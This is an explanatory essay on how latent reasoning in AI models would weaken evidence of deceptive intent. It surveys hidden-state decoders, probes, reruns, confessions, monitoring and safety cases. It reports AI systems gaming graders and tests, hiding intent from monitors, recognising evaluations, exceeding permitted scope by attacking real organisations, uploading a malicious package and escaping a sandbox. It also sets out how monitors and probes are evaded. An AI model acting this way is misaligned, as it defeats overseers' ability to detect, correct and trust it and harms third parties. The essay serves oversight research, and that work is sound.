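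2. The first copy, the verbalizer, reads *h* and writes a description *z*.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only *z* and tries to recreate *h*.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small error, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error further.

The error is the squared distance between the original state and the reconstruction:

error = ‖*h* − reconstructor(*z*)‖²

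The researchers compare this error with the error from always guessing the average state. A score of 0 means the descriptions are no better than that guess, and 1 means a perfect reconstruction. The study's NLAs started at about 0.3 to 0.4 and ended between 0.6 and 0.8.

The reward doesn't require the descriptions to make sense to people, so the two copies could have invented a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained them on summaries of ordinary text, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far during later training. In some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions became gibberish even as the reconstructions improved. In the final versions, paraphrasing a description, reordering its points or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

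A description can contain false claims even when it allows a good reconstruction of the state. When the verbalizer described a state from a prompt about a rabbit and a carrot, it quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. Such inventions were common, and training did not make them rarer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims recurring across several tokens were more likely to be true. They could check claims about the text, but had no similar way to check claims about the model's intent.

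### Unwritten suspicions and motives

Two of Anthropic's cases come close to addressing deceptive intent. In one, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer.

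The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone. A separate method, which traces how internal features affect an output, supported part of this account by indicating that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that result more than on the tool's. The timing of a reading can therefore matter as much as its content. If the rounding agent's states referred to fooling the developer before it edited the test, that would suggest a plan. If they did so only during the final report, the agent might just have recognised that the report was misleading.

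The other case involved Claude Mythos Preview, which had to complete a task without macros, a type of code shortcut. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True". Its written output contained no reasoning about this, but the NLA's descriptions mentioned a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it. The code alone showed that the line was false, but the descriptions also suggested a motive, which an investigator would otherwise hope to find in a chain of thought.

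NLAs also suggest that models recognise tests more often than they say so in writing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports signs of this awareness in 16% of runs of a destructive coding test, although the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and less than 1% in real conversations on claude.ai.

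For these figures, the researchers counted a transcript if the description at any of 50 random tokens mentioned a test. This method can miss a lot. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, its written output mentioned suspicion of a test more often than the NLA detected it. Even tokens next to the written remark produced descriptions with no sign of awareness. The method can also react to the topic of a conversation. It flagged two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal coding work, and both were about designing tests.

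### The audit for a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs could help uncover a motive that a model had learned to hide. They had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents describing 52 flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the flaws and to conceal that it was doing so.

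An AI agent then investigated the model and succeeded if it found the motive behind the odd behaviour, which was to exploit known errors in the scoring. Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the model's training data. Agents without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for examining hidden states.

This is an improvement, but most of the audits still failed. If each audit had an independent 12% chance of success, running ten would give a 72% chance of at least one correct report, but the developer would still have to recognise it among the wrong ones.

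The researchers also had an advantage that someone investigating an unknown motive would lack. Earlier work had already found a feature related to the motive at a particular layer, and they placed the NLA there. When they used a later layer, the descriptions mentioned some of the odd preferences but not the idea that connected them.

They also built the NLA from the model they were auditing, so its own weights may have contained information about the invented documents. That isn't a serious problem when the aim is to discover what a model has learned. But a description based on information in the verbalizer's weights could mislead an investigator who wants to know why an agent edited one particular test.

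### Checking a reading without the right answer

Researchers can't directly check a reading against a model's real beliefs, but they can change something that should affect a belief and see whether the reading changes too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for evaluation awareness. They compared tests with real use, rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, and pushed the model's hidden states towards or away from the idea of being tested. The NLA detected more awareness when it should have, and usually less when the prompts became more realistic, though some of those differences were too small to be sure of. This supports using NLAs to compare situations, but a figure of 26% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 26% of the time.

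A developer could try something similar with the rounding agent by rerunning it and telling it that an independent reviewer will recalculate every expected value. If the agent had been relying on nobody checking those values, a reading such as "the developer will believe the tests" should weaken. If the reading stayed just as strong, it might reflect only that the task involved tests and developers. Neither result would prove what the agent intended in the original run, since the new instruction could change its plan.

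Researchers can also edit a reading and see whether the model behaves differently. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, but its instructions contained a reward formula that favoured even ones. It usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors. When they added the difference between the vectors to the model's hidden state, the model gave odd numbers more often. This is evidence that the state represented the reward and helped cause the choice. However, the original behaviour was fragile and didn't appear in the public version of the model.

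Such an edit is harder to interpret when it has no effect. When the researchers tried to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", the edit worked only about half the time. The plan may have been spread over several tokens or layers, or the reconstruction may have been inaccurate. If editing a supposed motive doesn't change an agent's behavior, the motive may not exist, or the developer may have edited the wrong part of the model.

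### From planted misbehaviour to a model's own aims

Most of the successful tests involve behaviour that researchers planted, so they knew which runs to label, and the same token or training data caused the behaviour each time. Ramjee reports that earlier probes for such planted behaviour reached an AUROC above 0.99. A capable model that deceives people for its own ends might do so for different reasons at different times, and those reasons might not share one simple pattern in its hidden states.

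Examples for training a probe would also be hard to find. A developer could tell a model to lie, but lying on request may look different from lying to achieve an aim. She could use real cases in which an agent gave a false report, but she would first have to decide which of them were deceptive, which is what the probe is meant to detect. Some might be mistakes, and others the kind of trained reflex that Smith and colleagues describe. If she used chains of thought to label the cases, errors in the chains would carry over to the probe, and a model that reasons entirely in vectors would have no chains to use.

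Models may also learn to evade the tools. Ferreira and colleagues cite studies in which models or attackers altered hidden states to defeat probes. One study, however, found that probes were more robust when they learned how much weight to give each token. If a developer trains a model until its probe stops raising alarms, the model could simply have learned to avoid the probe. Similarly, the model that Baker and colleagues penalised learned to hide its intent from their text monitor.

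NLAs take too much compute to replace a monitor that reads text. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each hidden state, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A looped model would require even more compute, because it produces a new set of states on each loop. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that some information may be impossible to put into words. For example, a model might not be able to describe a hidden trigger, even if another method could detect it.

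Redwood Research (2026) was less hopeful, warning on 10 September that recurrent reasoning in hidden states, or agents that exchange hidden states, could rapidly make monitoring much harder. Sheffield and colleagues note that text is easier to monitor because its words keep roughly the meanings the model learned from human writing. Hidden states don't come with such meanings, so someone has to establish what they represent.

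The more hopeful results partly support this argument, because the methods often worked where the hidden states stayed close to language. DiffusionGemma's vectors are mixtures of ordinary tokens, and the NLAs needed plain-English summaries before they could produce sensible descriptions. The Coconut and CODI models that Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded had learned from written solutions. Further training could weaken these links to language, especially if it rewards only results. Developers would then have to retest their tools on each new version of the model, with fewer cases where they already knew the right answer.

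## What can actions, tests and later questioning show about intent?

A developer who can't read a model's reasoning or decode its hidden states still has a record of what the model did. She can also question the model afterwards and run it again under different conditions. To infer intent from this evidence, she needs to define intent in terms of the model's choices rather than its thoughts.

### Intent as a reason for choosing

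In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intent by asking what would make a different action just as good for the agent. In one example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. Destroying the car was a side effect, even if he foresaw it, because he would still want the fire if something else were going to destroy the car.

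More generally, an agent that chose action *a* over action *b* intended outcome *o* if:

expected utility of *a* ≤ expected utility of *b* with *o* guaranteed

Utility is a number that measures how good a result is for the agent. Suppose the rounding agent assigns a utility of 10 to the developer believing that the function works, and subtracts 1 for the risk of editing the test. Editing the test then has a utility of 9, and leaving it alone has a utility of 0. If the developer were going to believe the function works anyway, editing would still have a utility of 9 but leaving the test alone would have a utility of 10, so the agent would leave it alone. The agent therefore edited the test to produce that belief.

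Someone may act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. For example, a woman may give to charity to help people, impress her friends and save tax. Ward and colleagues therefore allow a set of outcomes to be intended together, as long as no smaller set would be enough to motivate the action. The woman intends all three results, but not side effects such as the newsletter the charity starts sending her.

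Nobody can directly observe a language model's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the definition. An observer fixes the outcome in advance and checks whether the agent acts differently. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions are equivalent for an agent that makes the best choice in every situation, given a technical condition about ties. Language models only approximate such an agent.

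They tested the behavioural version on GPT-4. When they told the model to make a user say "banana", it kept hinting at the fruit until the user said the word, but did not stop when the user said "apple". In another case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 translated the text to teach him. More plausibly, the added sentence alerted the model to what the text was about, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. A change meant to guarantee one outcome can also change the agent's beliefs or goals.

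The check for deception in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) requires that the deceiver intends to cause the other party's decision, that the other party believes a statement, that the deceiver does not believe it, and that the statement is false. In the rounding example, the statement is "the function works" and the decision is to accept the repair. The developer can easily verify that she believed the statement and that it was false, but she has to infer what the agent intended and believed from what it does.

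### Rerunning the edited test

To apply the definition, the developer would restore the project to its state just before the edit and run the agent again with one fact changed. The likely explanations for the edit predict different results:

| Fact added to the task | Honest error about the value | Reflex to make tests pass | Plan to fool the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Edits | Edits | Edits |
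| The developer will accept the function as fixed whatever happens | Edits | Edits | Stops |
| The test run will show a pass whatever happens | Edits | Stops | Stops |
| The finance team confirms that 10.13 is correct | Stops | Edits | Edits |

The second row is the direct test for deceptive intent. The others help to rule out explanations that the edit alone cannot separate.

A model's behaviour varies between runs, so the developer would need to run it many times. Suppose the agent edits the test in 60 of 100 ordinary reruns and in 20 of 100 when the developer's acceptance is guaranteed. The developer should also do another 100 runs with an added irrelevant sentence about as long as the guarantee. If the agent edits the test in about 60 of those, the guarantee probably caused the drop to 20.

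The agent must also believe the guarantee, and its other aims must stay the same. An agent told that the developer will accept anything may conclude that the task no longer matters and stop working on it. The developer would have to check that the agent still tries to repair the function.

Even a clean result shows only how the model tends to behave, which doesn't settle why it acted as it did in the original run. With these invented numbers, about two-thirds of the edits depended on the developer's acceptance, but the edit under investigation could be in the other third.

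### Changing the facts in a real incident

Anthropic ran experiments of this kind in its September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The researchers edited the transcripts at key points, let the models continue and counted how often they still took the harmful action.

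Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to that of its fictional target. In reruns of the unedited transcript, it acted against the company 69% of the time. Adding a registration record showing that the company was a years-old business hardly changed the rate (67%). A banner stating that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model read without changing anything. A firmer note from the operator cut the rate to zero. The attack therefore depended on whether the model saw signs that it lacked permission, and hardly at all on signs that the target was real.

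Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. If that belief explained the upload, evidence that the internet was real should have discouraged it. Such evidence, presented just before the model committed to its plan, raised the share of runs in which it wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the rate of actions outside its permitted environment stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route, and the model still looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of those runs.

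This experiment relied partly on written reasoning, because the rise from 11% to 88% showed that Mythos 5 had noticed the new evidence. With a model that reasons in vectors, the researchers could not have told whether it had missed the evidence or had noticed it and carried on.

The main weakness of these reruns is that they start from a transcript in which the model has already chosen a course. A reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Some of the persistence may therefore reflect a tendency to continue what the transcript had already begun, rather than a stable aim. Anthropic also warns that its edits and simulated responses can't perfectly reproduce the original environment.

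### Tests that a model recognises

Running a model from the beginning in a new environment avoids the momentum problem, but the model may detect that it is being tested. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1.

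The written reasoning changed what these figures meant. In 76% of the harmful runs, Mythos 5 seemed to treat the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it wrote that the infrastructure was real but dismissed the people it encountered as bots or actors. It never did severe harm while writing that both were real. What it wrote could be a sincere judgement or a convenient excuse, but without it nobody could have separated these cases, and the 82% would have looked like the rate at which the model knowingly harms real people.

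A model that recognises tests can also look safer than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 test runs (1%), and only when it fails to recognise the test. If a developer can read in its reasoning that it recognised 950 of the tests, she can set those aside and find 10 cases of misbehaviour in the remaining 50, a rate of 20%. If the reasoning is hidden, she sees only the 1%, and the rate in real use could be anywhere from 1% to above 20%.

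Written reasoning only partly corrects for models recognising tests, because they can do so without mentioning it. Without written reasoning, though, the developer would have to use less reliable substitutes, such as estimates from probes and verbalizers, or tests so realistic that models are unlikely to recognise them. Anthropic found realism hard to achieve even with an automated tool that built the scenarios, and its models were right when they concluded that those environments were simulated.

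### The record of actions and effects

This problem does not affect what a model has already done in the real world. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the investigation found that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI later identified the model as Mythos 5 and the action as a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they rely on.

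In some runs, the agent went out of bounds even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended, according to an AISI statement reported in Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Comparing the records of several runs, with no need to read the agent's reasoning, thus weakened one innocent explanation, that the agent went out of bounds because it kept trying when it had no permitted way to finish.

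Actions can be especially informative when their only purpose is to affect what someone believes. If the rounding agent deletes the log of its failed repairs after editing the test, an honest mistake about rounding doesn't explain the deletion. If it later writes new code that avoids its own "fixed" function, it is acting as if it knows the function is broken. Each action makes a plan to deceive more likely but doesn't prove one, since the agent might be tidying up or choosing a faster method.

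Anthropic's monitoring results show the value and limits of such a record. One of its monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, because references to a simulation led it to classify the activity as allowed. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. AISI's monitoring test with GPT-6 Astra showed a similar effect.

The result was the opposite for an internal research model that had broken into unrelated organisations' systems. The monitor caught it only because the model identified the harm in writing. Its commands and their results looked like ordinary work on a security exercise.

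A record is also useful only if someone keeps and searches it. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and missed an incident from January 2026. It found the incident in August while gathering material for outside investigators, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

### Asking the model afterwards

Investigators can also stop a transcript partway through and insert a question. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it had permission to access the company's system, the model answered yes 75% of the time. When the researchers then asked who had given permission and whether that permission covered a real company's live system, the model acknowledged every time that it did not. These answers suggest that the model had acted without thinking about permission, since it could recognize the problem as soon as someone raised it.

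Mythos 5's answers were less consistent. It acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of cases, but in 27% when the question said the answer would stay private. When it admitted possible harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It then withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. These contradictions show that at least some of its answers were not honest reports of its beliefs, but they don't show which ones.

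Even when a model admits bias, it may be inferring a likely reason from the record rather than remembering why it acted. When Anthropic questioned Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about these incidents, they admitted bias in almost every case, although other models had produced the transcripts. If the original reasoning took place in vectors, the record contains less evidence for that inference.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to report more reliably on their own answers. After a model answers, a system message prompts it to write a confession that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one and mentions any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so the model gains nothing by hiding a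 violation in its confession.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way. In one example, the model had to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. It put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence to fool the grader, then admitted in its confession that the counts were wrong. In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to reward both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it confessed to nearly all its violations.

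Averaged across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be about 9% if it broke them in half the cases and 22% if it broke them in a fifth.

The most relevant finding for models with latent reasoning is that confessions still worked when the model had produced its answer without any chain of thought. OpenAI suggests the method may therefore carry over to future architectures. But a confession mainly lists the instructions the model broke. The rounding agent might confess to changing the expected value without saying whether it meant to fool anyone.

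The training was also small, and OpenAI calls it a proof of concept. Almost all the missed violations came from genuine confusion, which is reassuring about that model but weaker evidence about one that deceives on purpose and has learned to confess honestly in training so that developers will trust it later. The method relies on the truth being easier to tell than a false story that convinces the judge, and this could change as models become more capable.

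### Auditing, monitoring and investigation

In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at AISI examined how much current oversight depends on features of AI systems that may not last. Their report, *Loss of Oversight*, draws on 25 expert interviews, a literature review and their own analysis. It concludes that those features are likely to erode unless developers act, and identifies more than twenty ways this could happen. The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning would become dominant.

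Latent reasoning would affect each of the three kinds of oversight in the report differently. Auditors check a model for dangerous tendencies before release. They can use controlled comparisons and many repeated runs, but according to Taylor's summary of the report, some audits are already at risk of being invalid because models recognise tests. If auditors can't see which tests the model recognised, they need tests that closely resemble real use.

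**Monitoring** means judging actions as they happen, usually from a single run. Taylor calls the chain of thought the most informative signal for this at present. Watching only actions provides a minimum level of oversight, which works best where harmful actions are obviously incriminating. It also tends to give a later warning, because the monitor has to wait until the agent attempts the action. A monitor that reads "if I change the test they will think it works" in the chain of thought can stop the edit before the agent attempts it.

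Investigators have the most time after an incident, and they can combine the record, reruns and questioning. They need logs detailed enough to reproduce what happened, a subject Taylor considers neglected. For an ordinary transformer, the text, weights and settings are usually enough. If a model keeps a memory in vectors between sessions, the developer must save that memory too. If the model's weights change during use, the developer must also save the weights it had when it acted, or a rerun will test a different model.

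In Taylor's personal view, developers can usually catch today's models deliberately doing bad things, for example by monitoring the chain of thought or because the models admit it. Latent reasoning would make that monitoring impossible and the admissions harder to check.

### Adding up the evidence

None of the remaining sources is strong enough to establish intent alone, so an investigator would want to combine them. The value of a signal depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how often it appears in deceptive runs divided by how often it appears in honest ones. If two signals are independent:

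odds of deception = prior odds × ratio of the first signal × ratio of the second

Suppose that 1 run in 1,000 is deceptive, so the prior odds are 1 to 999. A suspicious pattern of actions appears in 60% of deceptive runs and 2% of honest ones, a ratio of 30. Seeing that pattern raises the odds to 30 to 999, a probability of about 3%. An incriminating passage in the written reasoning appears in 40% of deceptive runs and 0.5% of honest ones, a ratio of 80. With both signals, the odds are 2,400 to 999, a probability of about 71%.

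In 100,000 runs, 100 would be deceptive. The action pattern would flag 60 of them, along with 1,998 honest runs. The text signal would then narrow these to 24 deceptive runs and about 10 honest ones. Without readable text, the investigator would have more than 2,000 flagged runs to sort. Later questioning with a likelihood ratio of 5 would raise the probability that a flagged run was deceptive from 3% to only about 13%.

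The multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent among deceptive runs and among honest ones. One cause can often trigger both signals. Honest agents that edit tests are likely to write about making tests pass, which a text monitor could mistake for a plan to cheat. Suppose the monitor's false-alarm rate is still 0.5% across all honest runs but 10% among those with the suspicious action pattern. The text signal then has a ratio of only 4 in those cases. About 200 honest runs and 24 deceptive ones show both signals, so the probability that such a run is deceptive is 11% instead of 71%.

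Different sources of evidence can also fail for the same reason. An excuse that persuades a monitor to ignore a model's reasoning can also persuade it to ignore the model's actions, as happened with Mythos 5. Without readable reasoning, a model that recognises an investigation could both behave well in a rerun and give a misleading confession. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers keep some sources of evidence out of training, and choose ones unlikely to fail for the same reasons as those they train against.

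The data transfers that AISI's security team noticed are more independent evidence, since they didn't depend on the agent's account of itself. But such evidence can lose that independence if AI systems help build the tools that record what they do. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) warns that when AI systems contribute to the monitors, evaluators and logs that later oversee AI, an attacker could target the oversight itself. To count a network log as separate evidence, a developer would therefore need to know who wrote the logging software and whether the agent could alter it.

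## Should safety arguments discourage these architectures?

The case for discouraging latent reasoning rests on the loss of evidence, since a loop or a continuous thought does no harm in itself. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Written reasoning gives evidence of a model's intent that no other source yet matches.
2. Designs with high opaque serial depth remove much of this evidence, because the model can do more reasoning between readable tokens.
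3. Nobody has shown that probes, reruns, confessions or other substitutes can replace it.
4. A developer who adopts such a design should therefore have to show what replaces the lost evidence.

The conclusion puts the burden of proof on the developer but doesn't ban these architectures. It applies only to models capable enough that the case for their safety depends partly on monitoring their written reasoning. A research group that trains Coconut on GPT-2 loses very little by giving up that evidence, because GPT-2 couldn't carry out a harmful plan anyway.

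### Do the premises hold?

Written reasoning has been the best evidence of motive in real incidents, but it is a less reliable guide to whether an agent has done harm. Some monitors caught violations when they saw only the agent's actions but missed the same violations when they read its reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats monitoring as one layer of defence in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) and says it works best against harms that require complex reasoning.

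OpenAI already uses other layers of monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system in which probes scan a model's internal activity, then reviewer models examine its reasoning and tool use. Other agents can investigate the full transcript. When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident, this system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and over 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But the replay tested all the layers together, on an incident OpenAI already understood. Repeating it without the written reasoning would show how much the alert depended on that reasoning.

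Designs vary greatly in how much evidence they remove. Coconut can remove all of it, whereas GPT-6 Astra still writes a chain of thought that helps monitors. Suppose an ordinary model can make three dependent inferences without writing anything, and a looped version can make six. The loops then newly hide only deceptions that take four, five or six inferences. Shorter ones were already hidden in the ordinary model, and longer ones must still appear partly in the looped model's text.

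The rounding agent's edit probably takes only two or three inferences, so it is a poor argument against loops. Longer plans are a better argument, but nobody knows how many unwritten inferences they would take.

The substitutes for written reasoning are unproven. Most successful readings of hidden states involved behaviour that researchers had planted or answers they already knew, and reruns show how a model tends to behave rather than why it acted as it did on one occasion. But researchers have not measured how often a chain of thought reveals a real, unplanted intent to deceive either, because that would also require knowing the intent in advance. Text has a better record in practice. Anthropic's monitor caught one of the company's internal models breaking into outside systems only because the model had described the harm in writing. Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI have not published a comparably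 detailed investigation of a real attack in which a verbalizer or probe played that role.

 That may reflect how new these tools are more than what they can do, so the third premise could become false.

### What changes inside a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) describes four kinds for AI. An inability case argues that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe, a control case argues that safeguards would prevent one, and a trustworthiness case argues that the model would reliably choose not to cause one. In a deference case, the developer relies on the judgement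 of another AI system. Developers have mostly used inability cases, which are the easiest to make but no longer hold once a model is capable of causing a catastrophe.

Schulz proposes a way to continue after that point, using the example of a model that tries to copy itself out of its developer's servers. The developer first shows that the model can't do this without written reasoning. She then shows that a monitor would catch any written reasoning that made it possible. For a single attempt, the two parts combine like this:

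*P*(undetected escape) ≤ *P*(escape without needing written reasoning) + *P*(escape using written reasoning that the monitor misses)

Suppose the two probabilities on the right are 0.1% and 0.4%, so the total is at most 0.5%. If greater depth raises the first to 5%, the limit rises to 5.4%. Even a perfect text monitor would then only lower the limit to 5%, and the developer would need another safeguard to lower it further.

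This argument can hold even if the chain of thought isn't fully faithful. Schulz accepts irrelevant text, and even latent reasoning about harmless tasks, as long as the model can't do the dangerous reasoning unseen. A modest amount of looping is therefore compatible with the argument, provided that the developer repeats the dangerous-capability tests with the loops running but without written reasoning, and the model fails them.

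Schulz warns that these tests can overestimate how well the model reasons without writing if it works through the problem in its reply, and underestimate it if the model fails on purpose or lacks helpful filler tokens. Tests can also underestimate looped models, since some let the user choose the number of loops. A test with four loops is weak evidence of what the same model can do with 32.

If a model reasons entirely in vectors, there is no text for the second part of the argument to rely on. The first part must then cover everything the model can do, so the argument becomes an ordinary inability case again. The developer could no longer use that argument once the model became dangerous, which is when it would be needed. Schulz counts designs such as Coconut as monitorable if someone can translate their thoughts, but the developer would then have to show that the translation captures dangerous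 reasoning, including reasoning the developer hadn't anticipated.

Testing the monitor is hard even when the reasoning is in text. Schulz recommends giving the model increasing help to evade the monitor, from a description of it up to reinforcement learning against it. Enough reinforcement learning produces complete evasion, so the developer must judge whether ordinary training applied similar pressure. For a control case, Schulz would require the monitor to withstand every evasion method that uses only prompts, because a widely used model will eventually be exposed to papers about hiding its reasoning.

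### OpenAI's version

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally amounting to a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls the safety case an aspirational "north star" and admits that the unexpected abilities of each new generation make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

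The guidelines are closer to a list of good practices than to Schulz's argument. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under them, developers should keep tamper-proof transcripts, track whether models recognise tests, set thresholds for blocking a run, and stop automated graders from seeing the chain of thought. The guidelines apply to reinforcement learning but not to deployment.

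Keeping graders away from the reasoning protects a model's tendency to write candidly, but not its need to write, which depends on the architecture. None of the measures The Indian Express lists concerns depth, so a developer could follow them all and still double the number of loops. Schulz's first test would detect a new dangerous ability if that change produced one.

OpenAI has since brought in four outside assessors to complement its safety cases, signing agreements with them in November, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A six-person team from Apollo Research will spend four months examining four claims. One of them, that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable, is close to the second part of Schulz's argument. Apollo will publish two reports, although OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential evidence. Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors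 but objects that they lack the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

### What critics of discouragement say

One objection is that developers may have little to lose by giving up chains of thought if these are already unfaithful. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* notes that GPT-5 has produced illegible passages and that models often leave out important steps, but it finds that models mostly reason in a way people can understand in the situations that matter. The omissions are worst when a model doesn't need to write out its reasoning, as when it uses a simple hint, and Schulz covers those cases with the capability tests instead of the monitor. The objection has become stronger since 2025, though, because Astra can control its chain of thought far better than earlier models could.

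Scott Alexander compares modest looping to adding extra layers. If both allow about the same amount of unwritten reasoning, it makes little sense to discourage only the loops. That is a good reason to base any rule on depth and apply it to both designs, rather than to ignore depth. Loops also deserve some extra attention because a developer can add more of them without adding parameters, and because some looped designs let unwritten reasoning continue from one token to the next.

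Avoiding these designs also has disadvantages. Results from Huang and colleagues suggest that a developer who rejects feedback would mainly need a somewhat larger ordinary model, which costs more per token. Designs that remove the text entirely still do worse on hard problems, so developers currently lose little by avoiding them. A developer who adopts one must also pay for new tests and tools to read it. But if someone finds a much better way to train latent models, the commercial pressure to use them could quickly outweigh these drawbacks.

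One company's restraint might just send customers to a less cautious competitor. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, complain that they make important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. They say the September pause in training was a real competitive setback. These problems are a stronger argument for a shared standard than for giving up on restraint. A company can also publish its model's depth without making the model worse.

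AI 2027, a scenario from Kokotajlo's group, described this kind of pressure in 2025. In March 2027, its fictional leading company gives its models recurrence and vector-based memory because text carries too little information. In one of the two endings, the company returns to models that reason in English after discovering that its AI is misaligned. Astra's reported loops came about six months before the scenario's date, but they are a much milder change because Astra still writes out its reasoning. The scenario shows how competition could lead to vector reasoning, but not that it must. Schulz points out that text reasoning could remain the standard even if something else performed better, because developers might hold back voluntarily or under government pressure.

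A strict ban on all vector feedback would also block latent designs that people can read. DiffusionGemma passes vectors between rounds, yet Engels and colleagues could reduce them to likely words without hurting its performance. The ban would rule the model out before anyone ran that test. If developers instead bore the burden of proof, they could present this result, but they would also need to show that the words reveal dangerous reasoning.

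In *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, Karthik, Liza and colleagues propose teaching a model to stop its forward pass early on tokens that are easy to predict. They expect that a model with less room to compute in its hidden layers would write out more of its reasoning. They were still looking for collaborators and had no finished result, but the proposal shows that developers can change an architecture to reduce unwritten reasoning as well as increase it.

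### If the text erodes anyway

Discouraging these architectures would achieve little if written reasoning were bound to become useless anyway. It can become somewhat less useful even without a change of architecture. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that hiding the reasoning from graders isn't enough to prevent this. A model that learns to make its output look safe may start making its reasoning look safe too. And because the output depends on the reasoning before it, innocent-looking reasoning can lead to outputs that score well, so training reinforces it. The paper also reports two measures that gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training.

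Developers have also let graders see chains of thought by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that this happened in some of the training of recent OpenAI models, and that Anthropic had made the same error. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which found no clear damage to monitorability.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can also make reasoning more monitorable, apparently by narrowing the range of responses. But monitorability was consistently lower on harder tasks, and training with longer contexts sometimes reduced the gains even when it improved performance. So the benefit may be smallest on the difficult tasks where monitoring matters most.

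Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried to improve monitorability directly. For each prompt, they sample several chains of thought, each followed by an output, and reward chains that help to predict their own output:

reward = (1/length of output) × [log *p*(output given its own chain) − log(average *p*(output given each sampled chain))]

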